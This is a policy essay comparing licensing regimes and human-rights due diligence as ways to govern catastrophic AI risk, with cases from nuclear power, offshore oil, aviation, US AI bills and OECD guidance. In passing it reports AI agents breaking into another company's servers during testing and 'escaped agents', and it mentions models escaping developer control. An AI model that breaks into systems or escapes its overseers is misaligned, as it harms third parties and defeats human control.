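The top limit rests on the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Below that limit, costs and benefits count. HSE therefore has a rule for how much risk may remain and when benefits can justify it, which the UN Guiding Principles lack.

The numbers come partly from comparison with everyday risks. HSE points out that a person's risk of death from all causes averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime, so an extra one in a million is tiny. Mains electricity carries roughly that extra risk and saves far more lives than it takes. The limit of 1 in 10,000 came from work on nuclear power and reflects what the industries hardest to control could achieve, though most industries do much better. HSE stresses that these numbers are guidelines, which it may adapt when the public is especially concerned.

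The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares reactors with the other dangers people face. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the two numerical objectives it adopted in 1986:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
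- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

If 5 in every 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, the first objective allows an annual risk of 1 in 2 million. The NRC thought this low enough that the plant's neighbours would have no special reason to worry. But it says the policy "was not a regulation". The law requires "adequate protection" of the public, and Congress left the NRC to define it.

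Neither licensing nor due diligence obtains anyone's consent. Regulators consult the public and answer to elected politicians, while the upper limit on risk restricts what a majority may impose on anyone.

### Why a large accident needs its own limit

The developer in the earlier example has a model with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a pandemic that kills a million people. Spread across 8 billion people, that is a yearly risk of death of 1 in 8 million per person, well within HSE's broadly acceptable band. A regulator that looked only at individual risk would have no reason to object.

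HSE sets a separate limit for accidents with many deaths because a risk that is low for each person can still add up to more than society will accept. It based the limit on the risk at Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames where many people lived close to hazardous plants. After the companies there made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable.

The American regulator's advisory committee had another reason for giving large accidents extra weight, which was to make companies work harder to prevent them. The formula it proposed in 1980 raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident with 1,000 deaths would count as about 4,000. The NRC left this out of its final objectives, which concern only individuals. In the withdrawn guidance, Britain's HSE later noted that research had questioned extra weighting and told inspectors to rely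 on expected deaths. HSE also said it did not enforce reductions in risks that were a concern only because many people might die together.

A regulator doesn't need extra weighting to object to the pandemic risk, since 1,000 expected deaths a year is a large number by itself. HSE officials extended the limit for 50 deaths to larger accidents by assuming that an accident with ten times as many deaths should be ten times rarer. Under that rule, the yearly chance of an accident that killed a million people should be no more than 1 in 100 million. The imaginary developer's risk is 100,000 times higher. For an accident that killed everyone, the limit would be about 1 in 800 billion a year.

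HSE intended its limit for industrial sites, so these figures are only an illustration. Still, nobody could show that an AI model was that safe. An AI regulator would have to approve models on some other kind of evidence, or tolerate much more risk from them than Britain tolerates from a refinery.

The limit also applies to each site separately. If 100 sites each had a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that killed 50 people, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 2% a year. Similarly, five AI developers could each hold a valid licence while the public faced the sum of their risks, unless the regulator also limited the total.

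### Three industries that need permission

Reactors, oil platforms and airliners all need official approval, but the regulators go about it differently.

| Step | Nuclear reactor (US) | Offshore platform (UK) | Airliner (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The operator submits a safety analysis of the design and site | The operator writes a safety case for the platform | The manufacturer agrees with the regulator which rules the design must meet |
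| Review | Regulator's staff and an independent committee examine it, and the public can request a hearing | Specialist inspectors question the argument and evidence | The regulator checks analyses and flight tests, often through the manufacturer's own staff |
| Approval | A construction permit and then an operating licence, or one combined licence | Formal acceptance of the safety case | A certificate for the design, then one for each aircraft |
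| Afterwards | Resident inspectors, with power to order a shutdown | Inspections, and a revised case after major changes | Incident reports, compulsory repairs and, if necessary, grounding |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain made safety cases the basis of offshore regulation after a gas leak on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Workers had started a pump without knowing that a colleague had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended requiring operators to identify the major dangers on each platform and show how they controlled them. He also wanted to remove responsibility for safety regulation from the Department of Energy, which was also promoting oil production. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE)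 took over, and the new regulations followed in 1992.

The Boeing 737 MAX went through the full American certification process and was still unsafe. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Under Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Boeing put a false activation of MCAS in a less serious category because it assumed that pilots would correct it within seconds. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees, and the agency's own engineers did not fully understand how powerful the software had become.

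In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The strict numerical limit did not prevent these crashes, because Boeing had put the failure in the wrong category.

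### Did accidents fall?

Flying has become much safer under certification. MIT researchers Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that airline passengers' risk of death per boarding worldwide fell by about 97%, from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Certification probably helped, but engines, pilot training and air traffic control also improved. Investigators also learned from each crash, which nobody could do after a catastrophe that left no survivors.

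No fire or explosion on a British North Sea platform has killed nearly as many people since Piper Alpha, and companies there report fewer oil and gas leaks than in the 1990s. It is hard to say how much safety cases contributed, because operators also installed better shut-off valves after the disaster and oil production later declined.

The nuclear record is more mixed. No reactor accident in the United States has killed a member of the public through acute radiation. In 1983 the NRC aimed for fewer than one large core melt per 10,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 years and at least five had suffered severe meltdowns, or one for every 2,900 years of operation. Those reactors were in several countries with very different regulators, and three of the five were at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled them together.

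Researchers who studied Japan's regulation before that disaster found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts beneath formal compliance (discussed in Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). A licence seems to protect people only to the extent that the officials who grant it are willing and able to look for bad news.

### What companies have done under due diligence

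Evidence on due diligence comes mostly from what companies publish, and researchers have few accident rates to compare. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* covers 200 large technology companies, including chipmakers, telecoms firms, online platforms and AI developers. It found that 77 had public AI principles, 41 had included respect for human rights in them, and 24 explained how they governed AI internally. None disclosed the results of a comprehensive assessment of how its AI systems affect human rights.

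According to the World Benchmarking Alliance, Microsoft came closest by commissioning an assessment of technologies licensed to law enforcement agencies. Companies may have done other assessments in private, but due diligence depends on outsiders being able to judge a company's response, and they can't do that if the assessment is unpublished. Progress was also slowing. Nine companies published AI principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 the year before.

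Human-rights due diligence has gaps in other industries too. In a 2020 study for the European Commission, only about a third of responding businesses said they carried out due diligence on all their human-rights and environmental impacts. Audits can also miss obvious dangers. Auditors working to a voluntary code had visited at least two of the garment factories in the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh before it collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people.

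After the Rana Plaza collapse, more than 200 clothing brands signed the legally binding Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Independent engineers inspected over 1,600 factories and published their findings, and brands had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs. Factory owners corrected most of the hazards. The Accord was still a form of due diligence, but like licensing, it relied on independent inspections, and a factory that failed could lose its customers. These features seem to explain why it achieved much more than the audits that came before it.

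### Proposals to license AI

Academic proposals for licensing AI appeared soon after ChatGPT. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that industry's own standards would not be enough, and suggested that governments consider requiring licences to release frontier models and possibly to develop them. In *Safe before sale* (2023), Stein and Dunlop modelled their proposal on American drug regulation. A developer would have to pass several approval points and prove that its system was safe.

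Kierans and colleagues draw on nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. They want developers to document their risk decisions thoroughly and a federal body to certify that they do. Because compulsory certification would be politically difficult, they suggest encouraging companies to volunteer by capping damages, as the nuclear liability law does. The cap would reward companies that volunteer, but it could leave developers with even less to lose from a catastrophe than they have now.

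Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Larger developers would have greater duties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the act as a stand-alone version of part of the broader Great American AI Act. Another bill from the same day would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

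Senate negotiators discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the government stop a release and would override state AI laws.

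These proposals would give officials more power over AI but stop short of full licensing. A developer could release a model unless someone intervened, whereas under a licence it would have to wait for approval. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further in 2023, outlining a licensing scheme run by an independent body. In September 2026 they were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

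That month a coalition of campaign groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards written by the government, and for mandatory independent evaluations before companies use models internally or release them (ARI, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026).

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the risk was imminent and involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026). The risk also had to be foreseeable and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety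 bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that judges would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judges would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft bill did not require them to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

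This is nearly the reverse of a licence, because the government has to prove danger, rather than the developer proving safety. The word "imminent" would also cause the same problem as in the Swiss nuclear cases, since an unlikely catastrophe rarely looks imminent.

The draft has some merits. A court could protect a developer from officials who wanted to punish it for political reasons, which is a real danger with licensing too. Hashim also thinks the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than those in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

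### Safety cases for AI

OpenAI has adopted part of the offshore system without waiting for a law. It has introduced safety cases for its own models.

A safety case for a model might start with the claim that its release will not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. The developer could support this by showing that the model lacks the necessary skill, using tests in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with its help. If the model has the skill, the developer has to argue instead that safeguards will stop people from using it. The developer would need evidence that skilled testers could not get past the safeguards, that staff would notice an attempt, and that thieves could not steal the model's weights. Writing the argument down makes it easier to see which step is weakest.

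But a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard that destroyed it. OpenAI's safety cases are more likely to become a formality than an offshore oil company's, because OpenAI judges its own arguments while the oil company has to convince a regulator.

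### Objections and replies

One objection to licensing AI is that nobody knows how to test whether a model is safe. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), by Guha and colleagues at Stanford, questions whether regulators have the technical standards and expertise to run a licensing scheme. Without them, a regulator might approve dangerous models or refuse harmless ones by default.

Regulators licensed nuclear reactors for years before 1975, when the first full method for estimating the risk of a reactor accident appeared. According to the NRC, they relied on pessimistic assumptions and several independent layers of protection. An AI regulator could do the same, for example by assuming that attackers will get past one safeguard and requiring a second. But early reactor engineers knew roughly what an accident would look like and could put a concrete building around the reactor.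 No such barrier exists for a model that strangers have downloaded. The NRC's 1983 policy also left out sabotage because there was no basis for measuring the risk, and deliberate misuse is a large part of the danger from AI.

Critics also worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. The FAA's dependence on Boeing is one example. Until the 1970s, a single US agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. AI regulators would be especially vulnerable because most experts work for developers, which pay much more than governments.

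How evaluators are paid can make this worse. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the developer, as long as the fee did not depend on the result (Stanciuc). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on all developers. Capture is a weaker argument for keeping due diligence, since a company that assesses itself is not independent to begin with.

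Licensing may also favour large companies. A $50 million application, for example, would take 0.05% of the value of a $100 billion developer but half the value of a $100 million start-up. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting developers of less capable models. Exempting all small developers would be riskier, since a small company's model could be just as dangerous. Kierans and colleagues argue that aviation's strict paperwork has helped innovation by clarifying who would be liable for an accident. But two companies build most of the world's large airliners, and if only two companies developed AI, they would have a great deal of power.

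The most serious objection to licensing before release is that it may come too late. Kierans and colleagues point out that a model can escape or be stolen during development, and that a company may use its best systems internally for a long time before releasing them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during testing, when no release licence would have applied.

Regulators could deal with this by requiring approval at more than one stage, as they did for nuclear reactors with a construction permit and an operating licence. An AI developer might need permission before starting a very large training run, before letting its staff use the model, and before releasing it. The first permit would have to depend on the developer's security and containment, because nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet.

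## Can due diligence and AI risk management be combined?

A developer needs its own way to find and reduce dangers, whether or not a law requires a licence. Frontier developers already have one, usually called AI risk management, in which staff test a model, judge how dangerous it is and add safeguards. Human-rights due diligence has similar steps but starts from the people a company could harm. Combining the two could spare companies duplicate work, and each might fill gaps in the other.

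### The OECD's guidance

The main attempt to combine due diligence and AI risk management is the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The OECD's digital policy and investment committees approved it on 26 January 2026, and it was published on 19 February at the India AI Impact Summit. It draws on the work of an expert group with more than 100 members from governments, companies, trade unions and civil society. All OECD member countries, 17 other governments and the EU back it, according to Abelson and Bijelic's *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* (2026).

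The OECD addresses three groups of companies, and a company can belong to more than one:

- suppliers of what AI needs, such as data, code, chips, computing power and money
- companies that design, develop, deploy or operate AI systems
- companies that use AI in their own work, such as banks and manufacturers

Most of the examples are for the second group, which includes frontier developers. But the first group matters too, because investors and cloud providers can pressure developers in ways that members of the public cannot.

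The OECD guidance leaves each company to identify its own priorities, rather than working through particular harms one by one. The OECD calls this a "risk-agnostic approach" and says it will keep the text from going out of date. One advantage is that the same six steps would apply to a danger nobody had thought of in 2026. But a developer could also follow the steps conscientiously and never look for the danger that matters most.

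To help companies start, the OECD lists examples of high-risk uses of AI. Loss of human control is not on the list, perhaps because it is not a use that anyone chooses. A developer that searched only for dangerous uses could miss this risk.

Abelson and Bijelic explain that the OECD wanted a common process because laws and voluntary codes on AI have multiplied and define risk management differently. A company that operates in several countries may therefore have to do similar work several times. They also argue that responsible companies win the trust of customers and investors and avoid the cost of rebuilding products to meet new rules.

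That commercial argument is stronger for ordinary harms than for catastrophes. A hospital will pay more for a model that gives reliable medical advice. It has much less reason to pay for a small reduction in the chance of a pandemic, because everyone else would get the same protection for free.

### Where the frameworks stop matching

Each of the six steps opens with a table of related provisions in other frameworks, including laws, technical standards and voluntary codes. A company that already follows one of these can see which parts of due diligence it has covered. Counting the entries in the OECD's tables shows where the overlap ends:

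| Step | Entries for other frameworks |
|---|---|
| 1. Embed responsible conduct in policies | 18 |
| 2. Identify and assess impacts | 18 |
| 3. Cease, prevent and mitigate | 17 |
| 4. Track results | 15 |
| 5. Communicate | 17 |
| 6. Remedy | 7 |

Three important frameworks appear under Step 2 but not Step 6: the EU AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Hiroshima code. Many companies use the NIST framework voluntarily. The Hiroshima code is a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed in 2023.

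Even the seven entries under Step 6 overstate the overlap. Two of them clearly concern repairing harm, the entries for the UN Guiding Principles and for the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which requires some large companies to carry out due diligence. But the entry for the EU's Digital Services Act points to an article on terms and conditions, and the entry for Singapore's testing framework points to a section on transparency.

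The tables are only a rough guide. The OECD warns that a listed provision is not necessarily equivalent to the OECD step it appears under. It also lists one method's "Access to Remedies" provision under Step 3 but not under Step 6. Still, the pattern fits the OECD's claim that its framework adds most on stakeholder engagement and remediation.

Consultation and remedy, which the OECD adds to the NIST framework, are also the parts of due diligence that are hardest to apply to population-wide risks. If a biased welfare system wrongly cancels people's benefits, a developer that adds the OECD's steps to the NIST framework would consult the families and restore their payments. But if the danger is a pandemic, there is no distinct group to consult and little could be restored. The OECD's additions are therefore most useful for the harms that due diligence already handled well.

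Legal force would help with both kinds of harm, and the EU directive has entries under all six steps. But according to OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, the European Parliament approved amendments in December 2025 that significantly weakened the directive.

### Different meanings of "risk"

The frameworks also define risk differently. In the OECD's glossary, it is the likelihood that a company will be involved in harm to people, the environment or society, including through its suppliers and customers. The EU AI Act combines the probability of harm with its severity. NIST also combines probability with the size of the consequences, which can be good or bad, so a risk may be an opportunity.

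NIST lists four possible responses to a risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. All four make sense when a company could lose its own money. A developer can transfer the cost of a lawsuit to an insurer, or accept a small loss. But a stranger who could be killed still faces that risk after the developer buys insurance, and the developer cannot accept it for her.

The OECD considers NIST's approach to handling risks "generally consistent" with due diligence. That seems too generous. A combined process that let a manager mark the risk of a pandemic as "accepted" and take no further action would lose the main thing human rights were supposed to add.

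### How campaigners and unions responded

OECD Watch spent two years pressing for stronger guidance and was disappointed with the result. It objects mainly that the guidance does not set out the wide range of harms AI can do to people and the environment. It also criticises the OECD for not confronting the danger that repressive governments will misuse AI, and for only implying that other AI standards are weak on engagement and remedy. But it values the guidance's six steps and its emphasis on consulting affected people.

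Trade unions were harsher. Their representatives wrote in TUAC's *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* that, without a discussion of specific risks, the guidance was "little more than a collection of broadly available information". They also objected that it limits engagement to sharing information and consulting people, without giving them a part in monitoring risks or deciding how to respond.

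Some of this criticism goes too far. The OECD does recommend a plan that lets stakeholders "assess and monitor" a company's due diligence, and one of its main examples is an employer that uses AI to dismiss suspected union organisers. But the unions are right that consultation leaves the decision with the company and that general steps are hard to enforce. It is easier for a campaigner to show that a developer ignored an instruction to test whether its model helps with pathogens than to show that it set its priorities badly.

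The OECD promised to fill in some of the detail with an online tool offering updates and worked cases, which it planned to launch in the week of 29 June 2026. On 21 July, RBCroatia's *OECD Launches New Tool for Comparing Due Diligence Policies* (2026) announced a tool that compares 20 due diligence policies from different jurisdictions. That tool covers responsible business conduct in general, so it seems to be a separate project, and the promised AI tool may be late.

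### Other combined frameworks

The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method also starts from human rights, and combines a human-rights impact assessment with the kind of risk assessment that engineers use. The Council's AI committee adopted it in November 2024 to accompany the Council's AI convention, but it is not binding. Assessors first study the setting in which people will use a system, then consult those affected, assess the impacts and plan how to reduce them. HUDERIA also covers democracy and the rule of law, so an assessor can consider damage to a whole society without first finding an individual victim.

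The US State Department published its *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in July 2024. It arranges human-rights actions under the four functions of the NIST framework: govern, map, measure and manage. Engineers who use NIST's framework can therefore add questions about rights without learning a new process. After the change of administration in January 2025, the department moved the profile to an archived website, so it is probably no longer active policy.

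Two more frameworks start from technical risk management. ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard, explains how to assess an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society, and fit that assessment into a company's existing management system. Its subject is similar to a human-rights assessment's, but it does not make the company answerable for rights as the Guiding Principles do.

UC Berkeley's 2025 profile for general-purpose AI is the most relevant of these to catastrophic risk. It combines the NIST framework and an ISO risk standard with frontier safety practices, such as setting thresholds for unacceptable risk and having skilled testers try to make a model misbehave. It covers dangers that the human-rights frameworks tend to overlook, but it offers less to someone who wants to complain or seek a remedy.

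### Releasing a model that might help make biological weapons

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to release it. In a trial, 100 novices use a version without safeguards to attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in growing a pathogen, and 24 succeed. Of another 100 who have only the internet, 8 succeed. The model also helps vaccine researchers, and a rival will probably release something similar within months.

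**Step 1: policies.** Safety practice supplies a capability threshold. For example, the developer might have promised to hold back any model that more than doubles novices' success until strong safeguards are in place. This model triples it, so the rule applies. Human-rights practice grounds the rule in protecting people outside the company and makes a senior manager answerable for it. Neither justifies setting the limit at a doubling rather than a 50% increase, or gives the developer authority to set it for everyone else.

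**Step 2: assessment.** The trial comes from safety practice. With groups of this size, the model's true benefit to novices could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 26 percentage points. Specialists would also study the other steps a terrorist would need to complete. Human-rights practice adds questions about who would suffer first. Organizations such as nurses' unions could help answer them.

Neither practice lets the developer reliably estimate the probability of a pandemic from the trial. They also don't give the developer access to the rival's tests, so the developer cannot work out the combined danger if the rival's model gives similar help.

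The third step is prevention, and safety practice offers most of the tools for it. The OECD describes a range of access options, from keeping a model private, to releasing it gradually, to letting anyone download it. The developer could first give access to vetted laboratories, then to the public with filters that block dangerous requests, while keeping the model's weights secret. It should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the model, who could order the withdrawal, and whether that order would be binding.

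Safeguards can themselves harm people's rights. Identity checks may shut out researchers in poorer countries, and monitoring for dangerous requests means reading private conversations. Human-rights practice gives developers a way to find and reduce these harms. But developers also face pressure to strengthen safeguards. OpenAI faces 38 lawsuits accusing it of failing to warn police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in Canada, according to CIVICUS LENS's *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026).

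On these facts, a gradual release looks defensible if skilled testers cannot get past the filters. Publishing the weights does not look defensible, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards. This is a judgement, since neither practice has an agreed limit on how much risk of mass death may remain. Neither practice can stop the rival.

In **step 4, tracking**, safety staff can count attempts to misuse the released model, repeat their tests and look for new ways past the filters. Human-rights practice adds feedback from outsiders, such as a vaccine researcher whose legitimate questions the filters keep blocking. Neither the monitoring nor the feedback can show directly that the safeguards have prevented a pandemic.

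The fifth step is communication. Safety practice supplies technical reports for experts and confidential channels for warning governments and other developers. Human-rights practice requires an account that ordinary people can understand and use to judge the company's response. Neither practice resolves the conflict between explaining a weakness and keeping it from attackers.

Commercial secrecy is a separate problem. In a note to its guidance, the OECD says companies should not have to disclose information that could endanger their competitive position unless investors need it. The note makes no exception for people whose lives are at risk. Elsewhere, the OECD expects companies to give the people they could harm all the information relevant to them, so a developer could cite the OECD to justify either disclosing information or withholding it.

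**Step 6 is remedy.** Suppose someone gets past the filters and obtains useful advice, but police arrest him before he grows anything. The OECD's experts call an event that leads to harm an AI "incident" and one that could plausibly do so an AI "hazard", so the failed plot is a hazard. Under safety practice, the developer would suspend the risky function, fix the filter and warn other companies. Human-rights practice would not yet require remedy, because there has been no actual impact. If the plot had succeeded, neither practice could have repaired the harm.

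A combined process would work better if it required a guarantee of non-repetition after a near miss as well as after an actual harm.

### Accountability or cover?

One objection to combining the two practices is that the language of human rights could make weak safety work look respectable. A developer could match its existing safety policy to the OECD's six steps, publish the result and announce that it respects human rights, even if no outsider had influenced the release. The OECD makes this easier by telling companies that they can meet many of its expectations by following other frameworks, though the expectations left unmet would often be those about affected people.

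The World Benchmarking Alliance's survey provides some evidence for this worry. Some of the technology companies surveyed had promised to respect human rights in their use of AI, but none had published a comprehensive assessment. The guidance is also voluntary. Caio Machado, a research fellow at Harvard interviewed by CIVICUS LENS, warns that without legal requirements, safeguards depend largely on each company's own policies.

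The opposite view is that human rights make safety teams answerable to outsiders. A developer that writes its own safety policy answers only to itself and can revise the policy when a rival gets ahead. Once it describes a pandemic as a potential impact on the right to life, outsiders can ask whom it consulted, why it considers the remaining danger acceptable and what it would do after a near miss. OECD Watch recommends that campaigners use the guidance this way, including in complaints to the National Contact Points that handle disputes under the OECD's standards.

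No published complaint seems to have relied on the guidance yet, but an unrelated case shows what such a complaint would have to overcome. In October 2025, a dismissed manager in the Philippines complained about several Australian companies. The Australian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2026) on the case lists factors an examiner considers, including the complainant's interest in the matter, whether the issue is "material and substantiated", its link to the company and any parallel proceedings.

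A public-health charity could probably show an interest in preventing a pandemic, which is easier than proving that it is a victim. The developer's own trial might substantiate the issue, if the charity could obtain it. But the Australian examiner declined to take the manager's case further, partly because the manager was pursuing the same dispute before many other bodies. A complaint about OpenAI's escaped agents could face the same difficulty while California's lawsuit continues.

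The Australian decision took eight months, by which time the hypothetical developer would have released its model and perhaps a successor. Even if a complaint succeeds, the company does not have to withdraw anything. So a combined process lets people question a developer's decision, but the developer can still ignore them.
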